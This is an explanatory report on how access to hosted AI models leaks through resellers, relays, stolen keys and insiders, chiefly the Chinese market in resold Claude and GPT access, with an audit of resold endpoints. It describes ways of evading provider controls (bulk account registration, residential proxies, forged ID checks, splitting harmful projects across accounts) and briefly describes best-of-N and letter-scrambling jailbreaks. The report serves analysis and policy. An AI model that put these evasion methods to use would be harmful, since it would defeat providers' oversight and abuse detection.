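# Leakage of access to deployed AI models through resellers, intermediaries and insiders

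## How access to a hosted model is granted and how it escapes

Most of the strongest AI models run only on computers that their developers or a few large cloud companies control. Users send text to the model over the internet and receive its answers, but they never receive the model itself. The provider, the company that hosts the model and sells or grants access to it, can therefore choose who uses it. Providers select users by country, ownership, identity or membership of a restricted programme. The intended users are the people and organisations that the provider's terms, or the law, allow to use the model. Leakage occurs when anyone else gets access to the model or a copy of it. It is a form of diversion, the general term for goods or services leaving their authorised supply chain. Officials also use that term for computer chips and prescription drugs.

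The definition covers both a student who pays a reseller for a coding assistant and an employee who copies a model's files, but hardly any measure that stops one would stop the other.

### The path of a request

Developers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anthropic's *API overview* describes this process for Claude, the company's family of models. The developer's program puts the key in the header of the request and the text for the model in the body. Anthropic's servers match the key to an organisation and to a workspace, a subdivision that customers use to separate projects and budgets. The servers also enforce the account's monthly spending limit and its limits on requests and tokens per minute (tokens are the word fragments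 that providers use to measure and price text). They then return the model's answer with a unique identifier for the request and the identifier of the organisation that owns the key.

At registration, the provider collects a phone number, a payment card and a billing address. From each request it learns the account, the time, the network address of the machine that sent the request, and the full text of the question and answer. It does not learn who typed the question, because anyone who holds a key can use it, and the network address belongs to the last machine in the chain, which may be a company's server in a different country from the user.

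Providers cannot treat that gap as suspicious in itself, because ordinary business depends on it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer use Claude to power products for its own customers, so thousands of people unknown to Anthropic can legitimately use the model through one key. A reseller's traffic looks much the same to Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a string unique to each end user, made by scrambling a username or email address so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. Anthropic offers a similar optional field. OpenAI blocks the identifier in a clear case of misuse, and according to its *Safety checks* it cannot currently lift such a block. Customers have a reason to use identifiers, because OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organisation over suspicious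 cybersecurity activity if the organisation has not provided them. But OpenAI does not require identifiers in general, and it has to rely on customers to ensure that each one represents a single person.

How long a provider keeps prompts and answers also affects what misuse it can detect. Many businesses have bought access with zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither. In June 2026 Anthropic ended that arrangement by default for its most capable models and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each request alone and then discards it is unlikely to detect the series.

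### Ways of selling and granting access

The simplest form of access is a subscription, which gives one person use of the model for a flat monthly price. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar subscribers from sharing their credentials, making the account available to anyone else, or selling or leasing the service. API customers usually pay by the token, and OpenAI prohibits its business customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. A subscriber who uses a plan heavily gets far more text per dollar than an API customer does, and resellers profit from the difference by dividing one plan among several people.

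Cloud platforms also sell access to models, and the company that operates a given model can vary by platform. Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry and on dedicated services within Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, but AWS operates it on Amazon Bedrock and Google operates it on Vertex AI. Who operates the model determines who can watch for leakage. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team copies each model it receives into accounts that AWS owns, and the model's developer has no access to those accounts, to the logs, or to customers' prompts and answers. AWS therefore polices Bedrock itself. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it runs automated checks, writes to customers about possible violations and may suspend those who do not reply.

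AWS's rules for sharing customer data from Anthropic's strongest models on Bedrock changed within months. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Under the version in place by November, AWS kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days and could review them, but passed none to Anthropic. This makes it hard for either company to see the whole of a misuse pattern that spans Bedrock and Anthropic's own API.

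An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, offers many models through one interface under agreements with the providers. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), users accept the terms of every model they use, and may not access a model from a country, or on behalf of an organisation, that the model's provider excludes. OpenRouter tries to tell the provider which country each request came from, but says it cannot always do so accurately. It may also cut off a user at the provider's request. Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, lets its customers send providers a label for each end user, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026).

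A relay does the same technical job without the provider's permission. It is a server that forwards customers' requests to the provider under other accounts. Chinese developers call it a "transfer station". Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, acknowledges that a relay sounds functionally identical to OpenRouter but says the two differ in legality and trust, because aggregators work under open agreements with providers, while operators build relays for evasion. The operator spreads requests among an account pool, a set of accounts or keys that it has bought, registered or otherwise obtained, and replaces accounts as the provider closes them. The provider sees a request from an account holder at the relay's address and has no one to ask about the customer who sent it.

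Some people reach models through their work for the provider or one of its partners. Companies that develop AI hire outside firms to test models and rate their answers, and those firms' workers log in to a dedicated environment. The provider approves the firm and relies on it to control its staff. Restricted-access programmes work similarly, allowing only named, vetted organisations to use a model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5 among the models that only approved partners may use. OpenAI adds a technical control for its GPT-6 Cyber model by requiring customers to first register the network addresses from which they will send requests, so that a copied key should fail anywhere else.

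The last kind of access is possession of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the provider. Developers of closed models give copies to very few outsiders, mainly the cloud companies that host the models. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so there is no restricted access to leak.

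### Who counts as an intended user

A provider's contract sets the first limits on who may use a model. Anthropic's commercial customers agree to use Claude only in supported countries, to supply information that verifies their identity when Anthropic asks, and not to resell the service without express approval. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) added a ban on organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Restricted programmes require individual approval but can still admit many organisations. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, through which outside organisations test its strongest models on their own systems, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

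Providers have different rules about who may use their models. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reported in July 2026 that Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong provided that customers do not use them for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI excludes Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese technology group may thus be a lawful customer of one American company while another bans it. Leakage therefore has to be judged against a particular provider's rules, and a count of "Chinese users" is a poor measure of it.

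The law also limits who can have access, and it may allow more or less than the contract does. The Atlantic Council found that US export controls did not then stop such subsidiaries from buying AI services, though that may have changed since. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described a newer federal AI model framework that the Trump administration had not made public, and said it was still unclear which models it covers.

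A provider whose customer resells access in breach of contract can suspend the account, end the agreement and claim damages, which Anthropic's commercial terms generally cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Breaking a contract is a crime only if the conduct also violates a statute. Paying for accounts with stolen cards is fraud, using another company's key without permission is a computer offence in most countries, and taking a model's weights can be theft of trade secrets. Supplying a person under sanctions may break both the law and the contract, since Anthropic's terms prohibit access that US sanctions or export rules forbid.

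Resale into China is harder to classify, because whether a sale breaks American law depends on how the seller obtained the account and who the buyer is. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) describes Beijing resellers who forward requests through accounts registered abroad, and calls the trade illegal. Qian notes that Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and that most relays do neither and go unpunished, although larger businesses run a greater risk of punishment.

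### Routes of leakage

The main routes differ in who breaks faith with whom, and in how much control the provider keeps afterwards.

| Who lets access out | What that person violates | Can the provider see the use? | Can it cut the use off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who resells | The ban on resale or account sharing | Yes, but under the customer's name | Yes, one account at a time |
| A thief who takes a key | The law; the thief has promised the provider nothing | Yes, mixed with the victim's own traffic | Yes, once someone notices |
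| A contractor who shares a login | The employer's rules and the terms of the programme | Yes, under the contractor's name | Yes, by closing the login |
| A recipient or employee who copies the weights | A duty of confidentiality | No | No |

A provider has the legal right to act against a reseller, and often the evidence, but its bans achieve little. Qian found that almost no one in the Chinese trade runs the whole chain. Some people register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers, and others operate the relay. Closing one relay's accounts leaves the suppliers and customers in place, so a replacement can be running within hours. A person who signs up directly under a false location breaks the same contract, but a ban then at least affects the actual user.

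When access is stolen, the unintended user reaches the model through an innocent customer's account. Anthropic's commercial customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, so the first sign of theft may be the victim's bill. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that criminals have misused enterprise customers' credentials, and that such cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It announces a scheme that keeps activity records in the customer's own cloud storage, checks them automatically and sends warnings, including signs of a stolen key, to the customer's staff. This helps a customer whose key has been stolen but would do much less against a customer who was itself the reseller, though Anthropic limits the scheme to customers it considers eligible. Cancelling a stolen key ends the theft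 but also stops all the victim's programs that rely on it. Customers can reduce the risk by using short-lived access tokens instead of permanent keys.

A shared contractor login is harder to detect from traffic alone, because a contractor's normal work testing a model can include asking many strange questions. But the provider has a short list of people who could have shared the login and a firm to hold responsible. It has neither when access leaks through a relay.

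Someone who has copied a model's weights can run it without sending requests to the provider's servers, so the provider can't cancel a key, search logs or filter what passes between the user and the model. The holder can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals, and can make further copies. Every other route depends on the provider's machines, so the unintended user loses the model when the provider cuts off access. Even then, the user keeps the answers already received and, with enough of them, can train another model to imitate some of the first one's abilities, a process called distillation.

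### Why leakage matters

Safety is the argument that providers and researchers press hardest. Qian points out that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could reach Claude the same way a developer in a blocked country does, and that the provider would see the relay's address instead of the terrorist's. The article cites no case of this kind. If a relay forwards requests honestly, the model still runs on the provider's machines and the provider can still refuse a dangerous request, so Qian goes too far in writing that the relay's operator controls the running of the model. But the provider can no longer tell who sent a request, and it loses much of its ability to link one request to the next. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across conversations and accounts, once exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Someone who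 split a harmful project into innocuous pieces and spread them over many accounts would leave a much fainter pattern.

Leakage also harms relay customers and the people recruited to verify accounts. A relay's operator can read everything that passes through it, including a company's source code. The operator can also sell access to one model and answer with a cheaper one, a practice called model substitution. Some Chinese developers have warned that the logs could be used for fraud and blackmail. To get past identity checks, agents recruit people in poorer countries to verify accounts in person, and the facial data collected can later be used to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

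Yet many of the buyers are people who want a tool that its maker will not sell them. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers of Chinese relays, and says they come because the prices are far below the official ones and because they have no lawful way to buy. Qian also acknowledges using Claude in mainland China through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. In early 2026 the White House and Anthropic each described large networks of proxy accounts as tools that Chinese laboratories use for distillation. Qian objects that the laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger public market. If that is right, discovering an account pool does not show whether a laboratory, a fraudster or several hundred students were using it.

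## The Chinese market in resold Claude and GPT access

Resellers have offered access to American models in China almost since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to a history by the pseudonymous blogger gogoduck912, the first resellers bought stolen or bulk-registered OpenAI accounts and sold access to them at one yuan per dollar of API credit. A Shanghai developer then published one-api, a free program that puts many accounts behind a single address, and many later relay sites ran on it. The blogger estimates that more than 1,000 relay sites existed by December 2023. Demand jumped in July 2024, when OpenAI formally blocked access from China.

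By 2026 the trade looked much like any other online retail business. Feldman describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Matt Lenhard of Vectoral, a company that tracks relays, investigated the market in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, which skybrian excerpted in the summer of 2026. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes that pay for referrals, and a relay directory that holds a daily lottery for API keys, with a cryptographic proof that the draw is fair. The ten busiest relays tracked by Vectoral received a combined 3.6 million visits a month. That figure counts website visits, so it is a better measure of shoppers than of model use.

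Price is only one reason people buy resold access. Qian reports in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* that Chinese software developers overwhelmingly prefer Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and edit code, to domestic tools. Qian put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones at the time, with an obvious gap in coding.

### Suppliers, relays and buyers

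Qian divides the trade into suppliers, relays and customers, most of whom never meet anyone beyond the next link in the chain. Suppliers called account merchants register Anthropic accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Text-message platforms supply foreign phone numbers for registration, card merchants supply a way to pay foreign bills, and proxy networks give the accounts foreign IP addresses. A few technically skilled suppliers reverse-engineer Anthropic's client program to find login shortcuts and changes in how it detects abuse. Other suppliers specialise in getting past photo-ID checks with forged documents or recruited people.

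The relay resells this access through keys it issues itself, so its customers never hold one of Anthropic's. When a request arrives, the relay's software checks the customer's balance, chooses an account from the pool, forwards the request and charges for the answer. The operator also has to keep up with changes in Anthropic's detection methods.

The buyers include individual programmers, companies that send internal work through the relay, and developers who build their own applications on it. The users of those applications may not know that a relay handles their text. Secondary resellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals on Taobao.

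Much of this account comes from people in the trade. Qian drew partly on informal conversations, and Lenhard's investigation relied mainly on a Chinese-language forum thread, according to Willison's (2026) summary. Traders on a forum may exaggerate, and they may know only their own part of the supply chain.

Separate evidence supports the division of labour, however. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports research by Team Cymru, a security company that monitors internet traffic. Most of the relays it found run sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service, both published on GitHub by a developer known as Wei-Shaw. The sub2api page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell model access through relays, seven sell residential proxies (connections that use a household's network address) and two sell accounts. One runs a content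 delivery network built for relay traffic, and the last resells image and video generation. These businesses pay to advertise to relay operators, which suggests that operators do buy their accounts and connections from specialists.

### Why a ban leaves the trade intact

When Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the operator loses any remaining usage on those accounts but keeps the server, the software and the payment arrangements. Customers may notice only an interruption. If the operator gives up, customers can switch to another relay by changing the address and key in their programs. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* notes that illicit vendors of AI access may provide customer support when a provider shuts down an account.

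Starting a new relay takes little expertise. Markovic reports that the current version of sub2api handles user management and billing, and that developers have made more than 8,000 copies of the project on GitHub. Those copies would remain if the original were removed. The project's Telegram channel has nearly 7,000 subscribers.

Bans still cost the operators money, and how much depends on where the accounts came from. If an operator pays $200 for a month's subscription and Anthropic closes the account after ten days, the operator gets a third of the expected usage, so each unit costs three times as much. Faster detection therefore raises costs for relays that pay for their accounts. It has far less effect on operators who use free trials or stolen cards, because those accounts cost almost nothing to replace. Stricter enforcement could thus drive out the paying operators first and leave more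 of the market to fraudsters.

Lenhard expects that as Anthropic and others introduce identity checks, abusers will turn to companies that build products on the models. Those companies often offer free trials or public chatbots, and they pay the provider for whatever their visitors use. Willison wants providers to offer strict spending caps on API keys, so that an application stops working once it reaches its owner's limit. Such a cap would limit the loss even when nobody has detected the abuse.

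### What the discounts amount to

Qian found that the standard price in the relay trade is still one yuan for usage that would cost a dollar at Anthropic's official API rates. At seven yuan to the dollar, close to the 2026 exchange rate, the customer pays about 14 cents, a discount of 86%. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%.

Lenhard found a far cheaper offer on one operator's price-comparison site, at 425 yuan (about $61) for the equivalent of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit. That is 1.8 cents per dollar of usage, a discount of 98%. A dollar spent on the package therefore bought about $55 of usage, but Lenhard mistakenly describes the price as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent". The 0.13 is 425 divided by 3,333, which is the number of yuan a customer pays for each dollar of usage.

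An operator who pays the official price cannot match either offer. Some relays top up ordinary API accounts with an American card and charge around eight yuan per dollar, slightly more than the official price. The table compares that rate with the two discounted ones. The last column shows how much usage, valued at API prices, an operator would have to get from a $200 monthly subscription to recover its cost.

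| Price of the offer | US cents per dollar of usage | Compared with the official price | Usage needed from a $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 yuan per dollar | 114 | 14% more | $175 |
| 1 yuan per dollar | 14 | 86% less | $1,400 |
| 425 yuan for $3,333 | 1.8 | 98% less | about $11,000 |

### Where the cheap access comes from

Dividing a subscription among customers is the simplest way to undercut the official price. With Anthropic's $200 Max plan, the operator gives each customer an hourly quota of tokens. If customers pay one yuan per dollar of usage, the operator profits once the plan yields more than $1,400 of usage, before other expenses. There is good evidence for this practice because sub2api includes a layer that converts subscriptions into API access. But a plan would have to yield about eight times as much to support the 425-yuan package, so that offer probably depends on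 something else.

Free credits are another source of resold access. Qian reports that merchants register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API customers, and Team Cymru also found that account sellers exploit promotional offers. Fortune (2026) reports that Sands, of the payments company Stripe, described a startup whose cost of acquiring a customer had risen to $500 because fraudsters kept claiming its free trial tokens. Some startups have ended free trials, which makes it harder for them to win real customers.

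Operators can profitably resell the $5 credits at the standard price only if registering accounts is very cheap. A $5 credit sells for five yuan, or 71 cents, which has to cover the phone number and everything else the account needs. At the 425-yuan package's rate, the same credit brings in about nine cents, and an operator would need 667 accounts to fill one order. Larger trial offers from other companies would be a better source of credit to resell.

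Qian also lists reselling other account holders' unused quota and buying access at corporate or educational discounts. Both methods are plausible, since they require no technical skill and the account holder may be willing to sell. But Qian takes them from public discussions among Chinese developers, and nobody has measured how much of the supply they provide.

Payment fraud can bring the operator's cost close to zero. According to Lenhard, some abusers open accounts with stolen cards, and others use an account and then ask the bank to reverse the charge, which leaves the provider unpaid. Lenhard also lists prepaid cards with a low limit, presumably because a provider can't collect more than the balance. Qian considers the share of fraudulently bought accounts difficult to verify, though the fraudsters and the ordinary account merchants probably share some people and equipment. A customer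 cannot tell from the price which kind of account a relay uses.

Some of the supply comes through the chatbots that many companies put on their websites to answer customers' questions, rather than from accounts with the provider. If a chatbot has no strict limits, a relay can pass other people's requests through it, and the company that owns the chatbot pays for the answers. Lenhard distinguishes this from "denial of wallet", an attack in which someone floods a service with requests just to run up its bill.

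Operators can also save money by replacing the requested model with a cheaper Claude or a Chinese model. Evidence for this practice once came only from customers' complaints, but researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security have since audited 17 relays and found it widespread.

Relays can also increase the number of tokens they charge for at the full rate. A coding agent resends the whole conversation with each request, and providers normally store a processed copy of the repeated part, called a cache, and charge much less for it. Each cache belongs to one account, so when a relay moves a customer to a different account, the customer loses the cache and pays the full rate for the same text. Qian thinks some of this is an unavoidable effect of rotating accounts and some may be deliberate, and says an outsider can hardly tell which.

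Losing the cache can erase most of the discount. If 90% of the text an agent sends is repeated, and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal rate, sending 100 tokens directly to the provider costs as much as 19 tokens at the normal rate. A relay that loses the cache every time charges the normal rate for all 100, about 5.3 times as many. At one yuan per dollar, the customer then pays about 75% of the official cost of the job instead of 14%. Few relays would lose the cache on every request, but customers cannot tell from a price list how often it happens.

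The evidence is weakest for the claim that resellers sell their customers' logs. A coding agent's logs are valuable for training other models because they contain long chains of reasoning and solutions that a human has checked. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that resellers discount access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs, but Qian calls systematic harvesting and sale unverified. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear source do circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their compilers could have obtained them with ordinary accounts.

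A relay can charge 10% or even 5% of the official rate without income from logs, although Qian argues otherwise. A $200 plan that yields $4,000 of usage costs the operator 5% of the official price, and a stolen card costs even less. A very low price is therefore poor evidence that a relay sells its customers' data, but it is a good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the accounts or the model.

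### Team Cymru's measurements

Team Cymru used network scanning data to gauge the size of the market, which is hard to judge from interviews and forum posts. Markovic reported the results in September 2026. In eight days of data, the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays, of which 9,456 ran sub2api and 1,353 ran Claude Relay Service. The count later passed 80,000.

These figures count servers, and one operator may run dozens, so they are a poor guide to the number of businesses. According to Qian, some Chinese developers have built private relays to avoid giving their data to a stranger, and a scan could count these as well as commercial relays. All but 58 of the first 10,867 servers ran one of Wei-Shaw's two programs, but Willison says that resellers mostly use one-api and its successor new-api. Team Cymru's method probably recognises Wei-Shaw's software best and misses much of the rest. The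 total could therefore overstate the number of resellers and still understate the number of relays.

The relays were spread over 457 host networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so most would keep running even if the largest host removed all of its relays.

Team Cymru also measured traffic through one cluster of 304 relays, rented from a few hosting companies in the United States. More than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the relays. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes, or roughly 3.5 gigabytes each, and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. The number of users is unknown because an address can represent one person or a whole office, but the traffic is far too heavy to come from a few hobbyists asking questions.

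Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and received about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru considered the volume consistent with automated, large-scale querying. Its researchers could not read the prompts or answers and said they could not confirm whether the relays' customers were distilling the model.

Coding agents would send far more data than they receive even without any distillation. Anthropic's API does not store a conversation between requests, so the agent has to resend its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its commands and all earlier answers each time. Caching lowers the price of this repetition but not the amount of data sent. If the first request in a session contains 20,000 tokens, each later request adds 2,000, and the model writes 300 tokens per answer, then over 50 requests the agent sends 3.45 million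 tokens and receives 15,000, a ratio of 230 to 1. The ratio in bytes would be lower because answers usually arrive in small fragments with technical data around each one. If this extra data made the answers four times as large, the ratio would be about 58 to 1.

Those numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the measured ratio is well within the range of ordinary programming work. The volume is also within that range. A request of 100,000 tokens takes up around 400 kilobytes, so 81 gigabytes is roughly 200,000 such requests. Fifty developers whose agents each make 500 requests a day would send that much in eight days.

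The ratio is slight evidence against the simplest form of distillation, in which someone asks many short questions and collects long answers, because that would increase downloads. It doesn't rule out a laboratory that gives the model long programming tasks and records how it solves them, because to a network observer that traffic would look the same as a software company's. Telling the two apart requires the text of the requests, which the provider and the relay have but the observer doesn't.

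The cluster's own traffic is another reason to doubt that the seventeen relays are typical. Customers uploaded only about twice as much as they downloaded there, whereas uploads were 58 times downloads on the connections to Anthropic. The two ratios should be closer if most of the cluster's traffic was coding agents' requests to Claude. Customers may have used other models, generated images or downloaded unrelated material. The 81 gigabytes are also less than 1% of the 14 terabytes, so the seventeen relays provide little evidence about the rest.

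Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies. A provider can use such a list to find accounts that send requests from known relays, which is more useful than waiting for each account to behave oddly. But the list covers the servers that customers connect to, and if a relay reaches the provider through a residential proxy, the provider sees a household's address instead. Seven of sub2api's sponsors sell residential proxy services.

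### The Chinese government's position

The Chinese government rarely enforces its registration rules against relays, and Qian thinks it is not especially motivated to cut developers off from advanced American models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, similarly says that Chinese policymakers and engineers have much less of a problem than Americans do with using a rival country's products.

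Chinese officials have been concerned mainly about data leaving the country. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about relays on its WeChat account. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry acknowledged the relays' convenience and lower prices, and said the market included both legitimate and unreliable operators. The ministry said some platforms lacked proper qualifications and kept customers' data on their servers without adequate encryption, so the data could be leaked or sold. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms and protect their users' data.

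The notice gives some official support to the fears about logs, but it describes a risk and doesn't identify any actual sale. It aims to protect the relays' customers and doesn't address the American companies' terms. A Chinese crackdown to protect customers might remove careless operators and leave better-run relays with less competition.

### Proposals for American action

Feldman argues that the United States already has the tools to act against the resellers. One precedent for sanctioning a middleman is from February 2026, when the US Treasury and State Departments sanctioned a Russian broker, Operation Zero, and its owner Sergey Zelenyuk for the theft and resale of secret American hacking tools. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026) describes this as the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Operation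 Zero resembled a relay in that it made money by passing an American product to customers its maker would not have served.

The law applies less neatly to relays than the comparison with Operation Zero suggests. Operation Zero sold tools that were trade secrets, while a relay sells answers that Anthropic or OpenAI would sell to any approved customer, and the model's weights stay on the provider's machines. An operator who uses stolen cards or stolen keys commits a crime that prosecutors know well. Someone who pays for a subscription and shares it with ten strangers has broken a contract, but a prosecutor would have to build a fraud case on false statements made at registration. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) says that relays sidestep US export controls, but the ban on Chinese users is mostly the companies' own policy.

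In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls for sanctions on Chinese laboratories that extract American models' abilities through industrial-scale fraud. Fedasiuk opposes penalties for distillation as such, because every AI developer uses it and any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. If the same standard were applied to resellers, it would cover an operator with thousands of fraudulent accounts but not a student who splits a subscription with friends.

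Sanctions would also hurt a large Chinese AI laboratory more than a reseller, because the laboratory has foreign customers, suppliers and bank accounts to lose. A small reseller in Beijing that collects yuan from Chinese customers may own nothing the US Treasury could freeze, and its owner can reopen under another name.

American authorities have more influence over the businesses that relays depend on. The cluster Team Cymru studied ran on servers in the United States, whose owners have to obey American courts. GitHub, where Wei-Shaw publishes the relay software, is an American company. Pressure on GitHub could also harm legitimate users, since Willison describes one-api and new-api as legitimate products that anyone might use to spread requests over several accounts. Screening new accounts looks less contentious. Stripe's fraud detector, Radar, scores each new customer by network address,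 email domain and device characteristics, and Fortune reports that the AI companies ElevenLabs and Lovable already use it.

Critics doubt that any of this would achieve much. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is pessimistic about stopping the wider trade that supplies Chinese laboratories with American models' outputs. The Atlantic Council points out that enforcement against resellers would leave another route open. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as having likely ties to the Chinese military, have all obtained AI services from Google and OpenAI through subsidiaries in Singapore. If the largest companies can keep buying this way, a campaign against relays would mainly affect programmers and students, who have no such subsidiaries.

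Payments give investigators a partial view of the trade. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted it, mostly as stablecoins. These are digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above their normal level in the days after American companies released new models. It suggests that buyers were rushing to use the new abilities, but says its data cannot confirm the cause, and curious programmers would produce the same increase as a laboratory. The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at the request of the authorities, which gives the United States some leverage over those 40 relays. The other 60 did not accept cryptocurrency, and relays commonly collect money through WeChat and Alipay, where the United States could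 do little to stop payments without China's help.

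## An audit of what resellers deliver

A relay's customers cannot see which model answers them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared official models with the versions resold through "shadow APIs", their term for what are in practice relays that serve regions the provider excludes. They made the comparison between September and December 2025.

The researchers found the services through code published with scientific papers. They started with 2,113 papers that had published code, all accepted in 2024 by two large conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for language processing. Of these projects, 92 used a model's API, and 21 of those sent requests to an unofficial address. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects with the same addresses, collected any new unofficial addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

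The researchers identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Work connected with the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations by December 2025. The researchers could not verify who operated 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time they finished writing. The search could only find services that left traces in public research code, so it probably missed many that sell mainly to programmers.

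### The services and models tested

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services closely and labelled them A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and they sold the models the researchers wanted to compare. Individuals ran A and E, while H belonged to a registered Chinese company. E offered several grades of access, some of which it described as reverse-engineered or degraded. The researchers tested only the grade that E labelled official, so their results probably overstate the quality of E's service as a whole.

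They tested eight models at each service: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Counting each model at each service as one endpoint, they tested 24 endpoints. None was a Claude model, so the audit provides no direct evidence about the largest part of the Beijing trade.

The researchers tested all eight models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. They also tested one model from each company on a legal reasoning test and on MedQA, which consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They sent the same three models harmful requests from two standard safety tests. They ran every test three times and sent the same questions to the official APIs.

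### Accuracy and safety

On the mathematics and science tests, E's models scored 2.64 percentage points below the official ones on average, H's 6.46 and A's 9.81. Some individual gaps were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 40 points lower on AIME through A than through Google.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. It answered 83.82% of the MedQA questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On the legal test, the resold versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google's API. Yet all three passed the researchers' check of the model's identity.

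Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model but reduced its step-by-step reasoning to save money. Reduced reasoning alone hardly explains such a large drop, since the official DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't use extended reasoning, got 73% on the same questions. Cut-off answers or altered prompts might also be responsible. The three resellers' scores were within one point of each other, so they may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting.

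The safety results differed too. The researchers disguised harmful requests with four known jailbreaks, and another model rated each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1. With one jailbreak, which scrambles the letters of a request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67. The resold versions may have scored lower because they were degraded and failed to unscramble the request, rather than because they were safer. With another jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through A and 0.02 officially, both close to zero.

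### Identifying a model from its answers

Asking a model for its name is a poor test. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, and a relay can also instruct a model to give a false name. Their method, model fingerprinting, instead relies on habits that are harder to fake:

1. The auditor chooses questions that different models answer differently but that one model answers in much the same way under different settings. Questions about a model's own training work well, because even invented answers tend to be characteristic of the model.
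2. The auditor puts these questions to many known models. A trained program turns each set of answers into a list of numbers, which serves as a point on a map, with answers from the same model close together.
3. The auditor puts the same questions to the unknown model and finds the nearest known model on the map.

Eight questions were enough to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to 60 models and used it to test the resellers' endpoints. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model advertised. Three more matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it. The table gives the closest match for each endpoint.

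| Sold as | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, but distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, but distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Older DeepSeek-V3 | Correct, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
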